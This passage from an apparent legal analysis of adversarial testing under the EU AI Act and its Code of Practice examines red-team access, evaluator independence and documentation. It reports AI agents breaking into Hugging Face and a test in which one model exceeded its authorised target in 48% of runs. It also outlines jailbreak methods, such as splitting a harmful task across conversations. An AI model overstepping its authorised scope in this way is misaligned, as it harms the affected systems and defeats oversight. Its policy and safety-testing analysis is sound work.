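Article 55 makes no exception for models with low capability, but it doesn't mention safeguards either. Instead of testing its safeguards, a provider could challenge its own claim that the model is weak by having testers remove the model's refusals and look for hidden abilities. If the model still solved only 20 tasks, the provider would have adversarial evidence about the risk without having tested its filters in depth. The article probably permits this, although no court has ruled on it.

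The argument has to hold for each risk separately. A model that is bad at biology may be good at hacking. The argument is especially hard to make for harmful manipulation, because a model may need little more than fluent writing to produce misleading messages for millions of people. The law presumes that a model above the compute threshold has high-impact capabilities, so the provider should also expect the Commission to want proof of any claim that the model lacks them in a particular field.

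A signatory may also avoid some of the Code's requirements by comparing its model with an older one that it has already found safe. The new model's benchmark scores must be equal or lower, and under Appendix 2.2 there must also be no known difference in safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. A model with the same scores but weaker refusal training may therefore not qualify.

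The model may also become more capable. If the provider gives it new tools or trains it further, its score could rise from 20 to 55. Safeguards that hardly mattered before would then be the main reason for thinking the model safe. The Code would require the signatory to complete a new full risk assessment before making such a deliberate change available on the market. That assessment would include testing the safeguards at the greater depth that Appendix 3.3 would now require.

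## Internal and external testers

Article 55 makes the provider responsible for adversarial testing but doesn't specify whether its own staff may do it. Recital 114, in the European Commission's edition, calls for adversarial testing "also, as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing".

### What "as appropriate" leaves to the provider

The word "or" suggests a free choice, so a company could use its own employees for every test of every model. Annex XI seems to allow this, since it calls for a description of "internal and/or external" testing. But if the choice were free, "as appropriate" would add nothing to the meaning of the sentence.

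The phrase makes more sense as a limit on the provider's choice of testers, which has to suit the model and the risk. Engineers who built a model's refusal training may be good enough to test a minor update, but if none of them has studied biology, they would be a bad choice to test whether a new model can help someone grow a dangerous virus. In the Code's glossary, Samwald and colleagues defined "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. That definition doesn't govern the Act, but it fits the recital well.

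One could go further and argue that providers must hire outside testers in serious cases. Since a recital can't impose that duty, the argument depends on Article 55, which requires testing that reflects the state of the art and aims to identify systemic risks. If nobody at a company can judge whether a model's recipe for a nerve agent would work, the company can't meet that requirement with its existing staff.

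However, the company could hire a chemist. Article 55 therefore supports a duty to use competent testers much better than a duty to use independent ones. Outside testers become hard to avoid only when a company can't hire people with the expertise it needs, for example because the knowledge is classified and only a government body has people cleared to work with it.

### "And" in the Hiroshima code of conduct

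The G7's 2023 *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* asks developers to use "diverse internal and independent external testing measures", and gives red teaming as an example. It recommends testing in secure environments and at several points in a system's life, particularly before release.

The G7 wording is close to that of Recital 114, except that it has "and" where the recital has "or". A provider could argue that EU legislators knew of the stricter wording and chose not to adopt it. But the resemblance doesn't prove that they worked from the G7 text, which is also less strict than it looks. Developers follow it voluntarily and in a manner "commensurate to the risks", so the developer of a fairly harmless system could justify using only internal testers.

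The G7 text can still influence how providers comply with the Act. Article 56(1) requires the AI Office to take international approaches into account when it facilitates codes of practice, and the EU's Code requires both internal and external testing.

### When banks must use outsiders

EU financial law includes an explicit duty to use external testers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a 2022 regulation, covers the IT security of banks, insurers and other financial firms. Some of these firms must undergo threat-led penetration testing (TLPT), in which a red team attacks the live systems that the firm uses to serve its customers. The team imitates the methods of real attackers who pose a genuine threat and bases its plan on intelligence about them, according to the definition in Springlex's *Article 27 Requirements for testers for the carrying out of TLPT*.

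DORA lets many firms use their own staff for these attacks, but they must then hire external testers every three tests, according to Article 26 in Springlex (2022), an online edition of the legislation. Banks classed as significant under EU banking rules, mostly the largest, may use only external testers. DORA normally requires a test at least every three years, so a smaller firm could go nine years between external tests.

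Firms that use their own testers face further conditions. Recital 61 of DORA calls for the supervisor's approval and an absence of conflicts of interest. It also requires that the threat intelligence provider, which researches who is likely to attack the firm and how, always come from outside the firm. A bank may therefore be able to test itself, but it can't decide alone which attackers to simulate. By contrast, a signatory to the Code of Practice writes its own risk scenarios.

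Article 27 also requires testers to hold a certificate from an accreditation body or follow a formal code of conduct, to provide independent assurance that they manage the risks of the test soundly, and to carry insurance against their own misconduct and negligence. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) adds detailed rules on internal testers, the test method and fixing any weaknesses found.

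This comparison weakens the case for an implied duty to use external testers under Article 55. The EU had specified in DORA when testers must be external, but it wrote nothing similar into the AI Act two years later. Penetration testing was an established trade by 2022 and the testing of large language models was not, so legislators may have wanted to leave the question to a code of practice. But a provider that hasn't signed the Code can fairly point out that the EU could have imposed the duty expressly, as it did in DORA.

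### What Appendix 3.5 adds

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to have adequately qualified, independent external evaluators assess the model in addition to their own teams. A signatory therefore can't use only its own staff or send all the work to a contractor, although Annex XI would allow either.

The requirement for outside testing applies to each systemic risk. A signatory might use different groups for biology and cyberattacks, but a thorough outside test of biological risks doesn't excuse it from finding outside testers for cyberattacks. The requirement applies within the full risk assessment, which a signatory must repeat when it has to update its Model Report. The signatory doesn't need to redo earlier work that is still appropriate, so a small change may not require a new round of outside tests. Its own staff can carry out the lighter checks that the Code requires at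 chosen points during development.

Appendix 3.5 calls for external "model evaluations", a broader term than adversarial testing, so a signatory might try to have outsiders run only benchmarks and keep all the jailbreaking in-house. However, the evaluations must follow Appendix 3, which includes the rules on attacking safeguards. If a company relies on its filters to justify releasing a model that could help make a biological weapon, it would struggle to defend letting no outsider attack those filters. The Code doesn't require outsiders to repeat every internal test.

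External evaluators need significant expertise in the risk and experience with model evaluations to count as adequately qualified. They also need appropriate information security and, if they will see confidential business information, an agreement to protect it. Appendix 3.4 gives examples of suitable backgrounds for members of any evaluation team, such as holding a relevant PhD, having worked in the field for three years, or having designed a widely used evaluation. These are only indications, so a talented jailbreaker without a degree may qualify through equivalent experience.

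### Two ways out of the requirement

A signatory does not need external evaluators for a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for that risk. This test includes the benchmark comparison explained earlier, and the signatory must also foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur. For example, if a new model is no better than its predecessor at hacking but much better at biology, the signatory may go without external evaluators for the cyber tests but not for the biology tests.

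The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published, or have gone through the full risk assessment and had its Model Report delivered to the AI Office. There must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The signatory must also know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes that signatories know this about their own models, but they will rarely know as much about a competitor's closed model.

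This exception could let successive models gradually diverge from the last one that outsiders examined. A model that relied on the exception can later become a reference model, and the Code lets signatories disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk. If each of five successive models scores 2% higher than the one before, the fifth scores about 10% higher than the original. The original might never have been tested externally if it was released before the Code. The Code counters this divergence by requiring a safety margin wide enough to account for uncertainty in the comparison. If a reference model loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

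The other exception covers a signatory that looks for qualified evaluators and can't appoint any. It must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable, so a borderline result may not be good enough without an outside check.

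A company could abuse this exception by making an offer that no competent evaluator would accept. If it advertises a month of biosecurity testing for €2,000 and nobody applies, it has literally failed to appoint anyone, but an offer designed to fail hardly counts as a search given the Code's purpose. The company must also justify its use of the exception in the Model Report, so the AI Office can ask what it offered.

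Even a good-faith search for external testers takes planning, because a public call of 20 business days followed by a test of the same length takes eight weeks, not counting time for contracts or security checks. Small and medium-sized companies can ask the AI Office for help with the requirement.

### What insiders do better

A company's own testers know how the model was trained and where earlier versions failed. They can test a new version as soon as it is ready and discuss the results with the people who will fix it. Keeping the helpful-only version in-house also limits the number of people who could leak it.

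Outside testing takes up the company's time and exposes its secrets. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) examines these drawbacks. Staff have to supervise the access, and a long test may delay a release. An evaluator could use a helpful-only model for a cyberattack or leak a way to bypass the filters. An evaluator that works for several developers might also unintentionally pass knowledge from one to another.

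The researchers thought companies could probably manage these problems with methods from other industries. A company can keep the model on its own servers and let evaluators work through an interface, give them accounts that expire automatically, and appoint one person to deal with them. These problems are therefore a weak reason to avoid outside testing, though they do justify planning it carefully.

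### Marking one's own work

Insiders also have a conflict of interest. An employee who finds a serious flaw a week before launch may delay a product her colleagues have worked on for a year. Even if she is honest, she may judge a borderline answer leniently.

Rehse and colleagues argued that regulators can't fully trust red teaming run by a developer or a closely connected organisation, because nobody outside can be sure that the testers had a reason to be thorough. They also objected that developers decide for themselves how to reward testers and what to report, which lets them pick the most flattering results. They proposed dividing the work among four roles:

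- the developer provides the model and commissions the exercise;
- an organiser recruits the other participants and provides the infrastructure;
- red teamers look for inputs that produce unwanted behaviour;
- validators decide whether the behaviour is really unwanted and how serious it is.

The developer should be independent of everyone else. Validators are particularly useful because, in the internal exercises the researchers studied, red teamers often judged their own success. This is a serious problem if they are rewarded for each successful attack, since they then have a reason to exaggerate. With separate validators, an organiser can safely pay more for attacks that are new or especially harmful, which discourages red teamers from submitting many versions of one jailbreak.

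Under this proposal the developer pays, as a company pays for its own financial audit. Paying testers for each serious new attack they find would give the developer a reason to test well beforehand. At €2,000 per attack, a model with 50 weaknesses would cost its developer €100,000 in rewards, while one with five would cost €10,000. Rehse and colleagues also thought it fair that a company should bear the cost of risks it creates for others. They suggested public funding or cheaper capital to help small firms pay.

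Auditing also has a weakness that would carry over to red teaming. A company usually chooses its auditor, so an auditor who wants to keep the client has a reason to be lenient. Rewards for successful attacks would motivate the red teamers, but the organiser would still want the next contract. The Code addresses this problem through its definition of independence and doesn't adopt the four roles.

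### Whether a paid contractor is independent

The Code's glossary defines an independent external evaluator as one with "no financial, operational, or management dependence on the Signatory" or on the signatory's subsidiaries and associates. The evaluator's conclusions and recommendations must also be free from the signatory's control. Contracts and conflict-of-interest policies are among the ways to protect that freedom.

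An evaluator can be paid and still be independent. The reference to contractual safeguards implies that the two sides may have a contract, and few companies would provide skilled testers for a month without a fee. Independence depends on whether the evaluator can risk displeasing the client. A laboratory that earns 3% of its income from a signatory can lose that business and carry on, but a two-person firm that earns 80% from the same signatory probably can't. The Code sets no percentage, so some cases in between will be unclear.

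A company's control over the work can disqualify a contractor as independent even if payment doesn't. Many companies pay freelancers by the hour to attack models. If the company's safety team sets the tasks, decides which results count and writes the report, the freelancers aren't free to reach their own conclusions. Their work could still count as external testing under Annex XI, which doesn't use the word "independent", but it wouldn't satisfy Appendix 3.5.

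A non-profit that refuses all money from developers may still depend on them for permission to test the next unreleased model. If that counted as operational dependence, hardly anyone who tests models before release would qualify as independent. It is more sensible to treat future access as a possible means of control, and to agree in the contract that an unwelcome finding won't affect it.

### What evaluators need to see

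Independent evaluators won't find much if they have only a login to the public chatbot and three days to use it. Appendix 3.5 therefore entitles them to the adequate access, information, time and other resources that Appendix 3.4 sets out for evaluation teams in general.

Besides the version with the fewest safeguards, access can include the model's chains of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), logits, activations and gradients. Logits are the raw scores for each possible next token, activations are the values its layers compute, and gradients show how small changes to its parameters would affect the result. The Code requires these "as appropriate", so an evaluator has no automatic right to all of them.

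The information can include the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation), relevant training data and earlier test results. Evaluators also need enough computing power to run long tests and repeat them, and help from engineers when something breaks. If the signatory uses outside evaluators, it may rely on their assurance that they have enough staff.

The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of appropriate testing time for most systemic risks and methods. A signatory could justify less time for simply repeating an established test, and may need to allow more for a new method. The period has to cover designing the tests, running them, correcting mistakes and analysing the results.

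Appendix 3.5 also says that the company must not undermine the integrity of an external evaluation by storing or analysing the inputs and outputs without the evaluators' express permission. A company that had the test questions could train the model to refuse those exact questions, which would improve the next result even if the model were just as dangerous when asked anything else.

### Three levels of access

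Charnock and colleagues criticised the Code for requiring "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. A company can claim to comply whether it lets evaluators retrain the model or only ask it questions. The researchers proposed three levels of access and linked them to the three standards in the Code's definition of "appropriate": best practice, the state of the art, and methods that go beyond it.

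- **Access Level 1** gives evaluators "black-box" access, which lets them question the model and read its answers but not look inside. It includes helpful-only versions, chains of thought and the power to switch filters off, with fairly basic information about the model. The researchers considered it suitable for minor updates or models with low systemic risk.
- **Access Level 2** adds limited "grey-box" access. Evaluators can fine-tune the model on their own data, see the probabilities of its output tokens and see how the filters respond. They also learn in detail how the company ran its own tests. This level might suit a model with a significant jump in capability.
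- **Access Level 3** gives full "white-box" access to activations, gradients and logits, along with a detailed account of the training data and the company's complete internal test reports. The researchers saw it as experimental, for example for models whose release depends on the evaluation.

Deeper access, such as access to token probabilities, can help evaluators measure rare risks. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of answering a prompt with a particular dangerous sentence. An evaluator who can only read answers could ask 1,000 times and still have about a 90% chance of never seeing it. An evaluator who can see the probabilities can calculate that sentence's probability directly. Companies hesitate to share this data partly because it can help others work out confidential details of the model's design, such as its size.

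The proposal gives evaluators and companies a common vocabulary. Reporting "Level 1 for 15 days" would be much more informative than reporting "appropriate access". Charnock and colleagues treated Level 1 as the minimum under the Code, but that reading is open to question because the Code requires evaluations in the full risk assessment to be at least state of the art. They acknowledged that following best practice doesn't necessarily ensure compliance, and they considered Level 2 clearly within reach of the leading developers, so a signatory would be safer with Level 2 for a new flagship model.

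All three levels include at least 20 business days, which the researchers sometimes described as a requirement, although the Code presents it as an example. They also pointed out that a model may change so much in that time that the evaluators end up examining something quite different from what the company releases. A company can reduce this problem by giving evaluators an early version to prepare their methods on and the release candidate for the final runs.

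### Outside testers after release

Measure 3.5 of the Code separately covers evaluators who examine a model once it is on the market. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent external evaluators adequate access, free of charge, to the most capable version on the market, its chains of thought, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories can provide this access through an interface, on their own premises or hardware, or by publishing the model's parameters.

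Unlike Appendix 3.5, the measure doesn't exempt a signatory that can't find evaluators, though it does exempt similarly safe or safer models. The signatory must publish criteria for choosing among applicants, and it may choose fewer evaluators for the helpful-only version than for the public one. It may look at the evaluators' results only to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and it needs their express permission to train its models on their inputs or the outputs.

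The measure also protects these evaluators from retaliation. If a university researcher discovers that a model gives usable instructions for attacking a power station and publishes her findings, the signatory may not sue her or close her account for it. She has to keep to five conditions:

- she doesn't intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission;
- she doesn't intentionally access or use sensitive user data unlawfully, and handles any that she comes across carefully;
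- she doesn't intentionally use her access in ways that seriously endanger public safety;
- she doesn't use her findings to threaten anyone;
- she follows the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

That procedure can't let the company delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, such as when criminals could immediately use a jailbreak that the company can't yet block.

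The wording seems to protect only evaluators to whom the signatory has given access under this measure. A hobbyist who finds the same flaw through an ordinary account would have to rely on the company's terms of service or its goodwill. No equivalent clause covers evaluators who test a model before release under Appendix 3.5, so their freedom to publish depends largely on their contracts. They are slightly better placed to reach the AI Office, because a signatory must include available external reports in its Model Report, subject to confidentiality and the evaluators' control over publication.

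### Who tested which models in 2025

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute collected details of outside testing from company documents and a survey. The table combines these details with Charnock and colleagues' figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Provider and model | Outside testers | Longest access before release | Deepest access reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | A week or less | Early versions of the model |
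| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine groups, including METR, SecureBio and UK AISI | More than two weeks, at most three | Helpful-only or base version |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed | More than three weeks, at most five | Preview version with filters off |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Unnamed | More than five weeks | Helpful-only or base version |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese government-linked academy | Not stated | Helpful-only or base version |

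The institute found no mention of external testing for the models it examined from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud.

Anthropic and OpenAI named the most independent specialists, but both reported giving them less time than the Code's example of twenty business days. This doesn't prove that either company broke the Code, since the period is only an example and some of the testing may have gone beyond what Appendix 3.5 required. But a week leaves little time to design a new test and correct its mistakes.

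xAI's answer is harder to assess. Charnock and colleagues wrote that no leading developer appeared to have given outsiders more than 20 business days, while xAI claimed more than five weeks. The claim comes from a survey response that didn't name the evaluators, so nobody can ask them what they did with the time.

The institute's account of Google DeepMind shows how easily outside testers can lose control of their conclusions. The testers chose their own methods and were paid for their time. The company's experts then reviewed the model's outputs, rated the severity of the harm and wrote the reports. In Rehse and colleagues' terms, the developer acted as the validator. The outsiders could still find things the company had missed, but such an arrangement would be hard to reconcile with the Code's definition of independence if the company's ratings replaced the testers' own. Gemini 2.5 Pro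 came out before the Act's duties took effect, so the company didn't yet have to meet that definition.

OpenAI's list of testers for GPT-5 included Microsoft's red team, which may not count as independent. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and sells products built on its models, so it has a large financial interest in their success. The Code excludes evaluators who depend on the signatory, and one could argue that a company of Microsoft's size doesn't depend on OpenAI, but the definition's reference to conflict-of-interest policies seems meant to address financial interests like this one. OpenAI had several other testers without such an interest, so it didn't need to rely on Microsoft's independence.

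Publication rights also varied. Z.ai told the institute that evaluators could publish after release without the company's approval. OpenAI allowed the same for tests that evaluators ran independently on the released model, but confidentiality agreements required its approval for findings from before release. Anthropic and xAI allowed publication after a review in which they might remove material. A company can use such a review to remove dangerous details, such as a working jailbreak, or embarrassing ones, and readers of the published report may be unable to tell which it removed.

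The timing of the tests also matters. OpenAI's external tests of GPT-5 finished after the company had deployed the model widely among its own staff, whereas xAI and Z.ai reported finishing theirs before that stage. Testing before public release is usually early enough to address criminal misuse, but it may be too late for loss of control, because a model with access to a company's internal systems could cause harm before any customer has used it.

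## What must be documented

Nobody can judge whether a test came too late, or whether the testers had enough time, unless the provider kept a record of it. A provider might write that experts red-teamed its model extensively and that it fixed the problems they found. That is close to useless, because it would fit a month of skilled attacks as well as an afternoon of casual ones. A useful record lets someone who wasn't there work out:

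- what the testers attacked, including the exact version, its system prompt and whether the filters were on;
- who they were, what they knew about the risk and who employed them;
- what they had to work with, such as hours, tools, computing power and access to a helpful-only version;
- what they found, including how many attempts failed;
- what the provider changed afterwards, and whether anyone attacked the changed version.

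People often forget the last item. A patch may block the exact wording that a tester used and leave a close variant working.

### Measures and results

Annex XI requires a description of the measures a provider put in place for adversarial testing. Read on its own, this requirement covers only the testing arrangements, not the results. A company could report that it hired 40 testers for four weeks and gave them a helpful-only version of the model, without disclosing that they made the model fail on the second day.

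However, the annex separately requires the results of the provider's evaluations, which include adversarial testing, so the results belong in the file too.

Test results are just as hard to use without a description of the measures used to conduct the testing. If a provider reports only that three attacks succeeded, the model may be robust or the testers may have made little effort.

For signatories, the Code's Transparency chapter assigns this part of Annex XI to Measure 10.1 of the Safety and Security chapter (European Commission, 2025). That measure requires a detailed description of all model evaluations under the Safety and Security chapter, "including their results and strategies". Signatories must also send the AI Office a Model Report for each model, though one report may cover several closely connected models. A provider that has not signed the Code does not have to send a Model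 Report, but it must still have the Annex XI documentation ready if the AI Office asks for it.

### What goes into the Model Report

Under Measure 7.3, the Model Report must describe how the signatory conducted each relevant evaluation, what tasks the evaluation involved, and how the evaluators scored the answers and elicited the model's abilities. It must also compare scores across model versions and test settings, and with human baselines where these apply.

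The scoring method can greatly change a result. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) says that Anthropic reported some results for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as "pass@5", which counts a task as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds. If a model solves a task in 10% of independent attempts, it has about a 41% chance of solving it at least once in five. A reader who doesn't know the scoring method can't tell whether a 41% score is the model's success rate with one attempt or with five.

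The signatory must provide all results that are relevant to understanding the systemic risks. This makes it harder to report only the flattering ones, a fault Rehse and colleagues saw in internal red teaming. Failed attacks are relevant too, since three successes in ten attempts mean something different from three in 10,000.

The Code is less exact about how the provider must document what it changed after a test. The report must describe all the safeguards, explain how they meet the robustness requirement and state their limitations. It need not expressly link each finding to a fix. A careful signatory would include those links anyway, because the AI Office will want to know what happened to a serious weakness.

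### Five random samples

Measure 7.3 also requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that others can interpret the results independently. The AI Office can ask for a sufficiently large number of further samples.

This works well for a benchmark. If a model answers 1,000 biology questions, the AI Office can tell from five of them roughly how hard the questions are and whether the marking makes sense. No single question matters much, because the result is an average.

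In a red-team exercise, one successful attack may matter more than thousands of failed ones. Suppose testers make 5,000 attempts and three succeed. Five random samples would have about a 0.3% chance of including any of the three, so the AI Office would almost certainly receive only failed attempts. Enlarging the random sample would be inefficient, because it would take about 1,030 samples to have an even chance of including a success.

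Samwald and colleagues dealt with this by adding a rule on trajectories, which are step-by-step records of what a model did in a run. If trajectories "materially inform the understanding of a systemic risk", the signatory must provide them as well. A trajectory in which a jailbreak produced instructions for a weapon plainly meets this test, as does a near miss in which the model gave most of the answer before a filter cut it off.

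This rule's weakness is that the signatory decides which trajectories are informative. The duty to report all relevant results offers some protection, since a reader who sees three successes reported but only one transcript can ask why the other two are missing. But a success that the graders wrongly marked as a failure would appear neither among the reported successes nor in the transcripts.

Random samples can help expose grading errors if the errors are common. If graders had misjudged 30% of the outputs, five samples would have about an 83% chance of including at least one mistake. If they had misjudged only one output, the samples would rarely include it.

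The Code lists single outputs and whole trajectories as possible samples without specifying when to use which. If a tester splits a dangerous task into six questions that each look harmless, the signatory should count the whole conversation as one sample. The Code also doesn't specify where one evaluation ends and the next begins. A company that treats 40 red-team exercises as a single evaluation must provide five samples, but if it treats them separately it must provide 200.

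### Records from outside testers

The Model Report must describe the access and resources that both internal teams and independent external evaluators received. The signatory can instead arrange for the external evaluators to send this information directly to the AI Office at the same time as the report. This option is useful if the signatory and the evaluators disagree about whether the access was adequate.

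Measure 7.4 requires the signatory to attach any available external reports, subject to confidentiality. Attaching a report doesn't imply that the signatory endorses it. The signatory must also explain why it chose its external evaluators or, if it used none, which exception applied.

The sample rule is awkward to apply to external testing. A signatory must give the AI Office random samples from each relevant evaluation, but it needs the external evaluators' permission to store or analyse their test data. The simplest solution is a contract that lets the evaluators draw the samples and send them to the AI Office themselves.

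Governments may also affect which external reports exist. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes reports that the White House asked both companies not to share models launched on 22 September 2026 with Britain's AISI until American authorities had tested them. AISI's director had already written that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1 when it came out. A signatory in this position could still use American evaluators, but if they worked for a government agency and kept their findings secret, it might have no report available to attach, though it would still have to report the relevant results it had. The AI Office's first formal requests for information, in August 2026, covered external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

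### When the report is due and how long records last

A signatory must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. The signatory may take up to 15 more business days if it supplies an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report must give the reasons for going ahead and any material changes to the risk landscape, but it need not include the test records under Measure 7.3. A model could therefore be in public use for three weeks before the AI Office sees any test transcripts.

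A signatory must update the report when something materially undermines the case for the model's safety. For its most capable models, it must normally do so at least every six months. Each update must list the changes and the reasons for them.

Measure 10.1 covers the fuller file that stays with the signatory. This file describes the evaluations and safeguards in detail, and the signatory must keep it for at least 10 years after placing the model on the market. If the model contributes to a disaster in its sixth year on the market, the AI Office can still find out whether the testers had warned of the weakness.

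The ten-year retention period starts when the model is released. Read literally, the measure would let a company discard the record of a test done nine years after release only a year later. The Code's rule for serious incidents avoids this by requiring companies to keep records for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later.

Measure 10.1 requires descriptions and doesn't mention raw logs. Deleting the logs would still be unwise, because the AI Office can ask for more samples and the Code requires evaluations to be reproducible. A colleague can reproduce a red teamer's test by sending her prompts to the same version of the model again, but only if the company has kept the prompts, the settings and that version.

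### The decision to stop

Documenting methods and results still leaves out some of the judgements behind a test. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) objected that providers don't have to disclose certain choices as decisions, such as when to stop testing or what counts as a conclusive evaluation. She proposed a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without requiring providers to make them in a particular way.

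Measure 10.1 partly answers this objection. Signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment, and of their reasons for relying on a particular best practice or state-of-the-art method. Ending a red-team exercise while testers are still finding new jailbreaks is surely a key decision. But signatories have to produce this information only on request, and may compile it then. It is also unclear whether the ten-year rule applies to key decisions, because it comes before the passage on them. Martino Lena's objection is stronger for providers that haven't signed the Code, which have no such duty, and for the public, which doesn't see these records.

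### Who may read the records

The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except any that national security laws require. Article 78 of the Act requires the Office to protect confidential information such as trade secrets.

The public may get much less, because Measure 10.2 requires a signatory to publish a summarised version only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary includes high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards, but omits sensitive commercial information and anything that would make the safeguards less effective. No summary is necessary if the model is similarly safe or safer than a reference model.

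A good reason to keep working attacks secret is that anyone can copy a published jailbreak, and the company may need weeks to block it. The danger lasts even longer for an open-weight model.

Outsiders therefore can't check what a company claims about its tests. They can check claims about training data more easily, because the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted those summaries, scored nearly all of them and identified models that seemed to lack one. Nobody outside the AI Office and the companies could make a similar count of Model Reports.

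But the need to keep an attack secret doesn't justify withholding everything else about the test. In their study of Anthropic's filters, Cunningham and colleagues published the hours of red teaming, the criterion for a successful attack and the refusal rate, none of which would help a criminal much. A company can usually publish this kind of information and withhold the prompts.

### A model entry

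An entry for a single invented test might read as follows:

> **Test 14, 3–28 May 2027.** Ten testers, six from an outside firm, tried to get help with breaking into hospital networks. All had at least three years' experience in network security. They attacked release candidate 3 with its refusal training and filters on, and had a terminal, replacement accounts and 1,200 hours in total. They made 5,000 attempts. Two graders, who didn't know who had written each prompt, counted an answer as a success if it would save an amateur at least a day's work. Three attempts succeeded, all by one tester who spread the task over several conversations. Her first success took 31 hours. She was still finding variants when the exercise ended because the contract had expired. On 7 June the provider changed the filter to examine related conversations together. The same tester then attacked release candidate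 4 for 40 hours without success. The new filter blocks 0.9% of harmless security questions, up from 0.4%. Nobody tested languages other than English and French. File 14-C contains the three successful transcripts, five random samples and the prompts for repeating the test.

The public version could leave out how the tester split up the task, and file 14-C, and keep nearly everything else.

### What OpenAI published about Astra

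OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, describes the model as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol. It bases this finding on offline tests and on internal and external jailbreak testing. OpenAI also retried jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new rounds of automated red teaming. This gives a fair idea of the kinds of test, but the statement itself contains no success rate, number of attempts or hours of work.

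In a separate post on the path to Astra's release, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%, which is a large improvement if the requests were equally hard for both models. To judge the remaining 8.5%, a reader would also need to know whether those answers were useful to an attacker and whether OpenAI's other safeguards would have stopped them.

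After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI also built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. In its model announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, while Astra did so 0% of the time. It is unclear from this sentence whether Astra also ran without those safeguards. The number of runs also matters, because a model that oversteps in 5% of runs would have about an 8% chance of a perfect score in 50 runs but almost none in 1,000. If the result is relevant to a systemic risk, Measure 7.3 would require the Model Report to explain how OpenAI conducted such a test and how the settings compared.

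OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public summary of its risk-management policy under the Code. It explains how OpenAI interprets results, which isn't clear from the figures for Astra. OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and uses red teaming by human experts to check its automated test results. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold because it couldn't rule out that the model had done so.

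The framework sets out three risk tiers each for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for loss of control. It sets out none for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI believes companies may address better by monitoring after release than by evaluating models beforehand. The Code requires measurable tiers and model evaluations for all four risks. The unredacted framework that goes to the AI Office may contain more on manipulation, but the public summary doesn't state what result would lead OpenAI to judge that risk unacceptable.

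## How the Commission can check and enforce the duty

Providers don't need the Commission's approval before they release a model. The Commission checks compliance mostly by asking for evidence, so a provider has to decide in advance how it would prove it tested its model properly.

### What following the Code proves

Under Articles 55(2) and 56, a provider can show compliance by following a harmonised standard or a code of practice, or by "alternative adequate means". A standard would be the safest basis because following one creates a presumption of conformity. No standard covers adversarial testing yet, so for now a provider must choose between the Code and a method of its own.

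Signing the Code gives a provider no presumption of conformity, according to a recital in the Council of the EU's text of the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act. The recital describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect". The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, a form of secondary legislation. The Commission must instead assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publish its assessment.

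Adherence to the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, so a signatory that follows every measure could still be in breach of the Act. Nor does departing from the Code necessarily breach the Act. For example, a signatory that skips the outside evaluators without a valid excuse breaks its commitment under Appendix 3.5, but the Commission can fine it only for infringing the Act, and Article 55 doesn't expressly require outside evaluators. The Commission would have to argue that the company's own tests fell below the state of the art or couldn't identify the risks. The signatory could no longer cite the Code as proof on this point and would have to justify its testing in some other way.

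### Signatories and non-signatories

The European Commission's list of signatories has 21 names, plus xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Besides the best-known developers, the list includes Cohere, IBM and ServiceNow, and smaller European firms such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on it. The number of signatories is a poor measure of how many companies follow the rules on adversarial testing, because the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to companies with a model that carries systemic risk.

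xAI has to show by alternative adequate means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. A company that hasn't signed the Safety and Security chapter is in the same position for adversarial testing. The Act doesn't define "adequate". A sensible approach would be to go through the Code's provisions on testing and explain, for each, whether the company does the same, does something equivalent or considers it unnecessary. For example, a company might replace hired evaluators with a public contest that pays for jailbreaks. It would then need to show who took part, which version they attacked and whether anyone with relevant expertise judged the results.

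The main disadvantage of not signing is uncertainty, because the company won't know whether its method is adequate until the Commission has assessed it.

### Requests for documents

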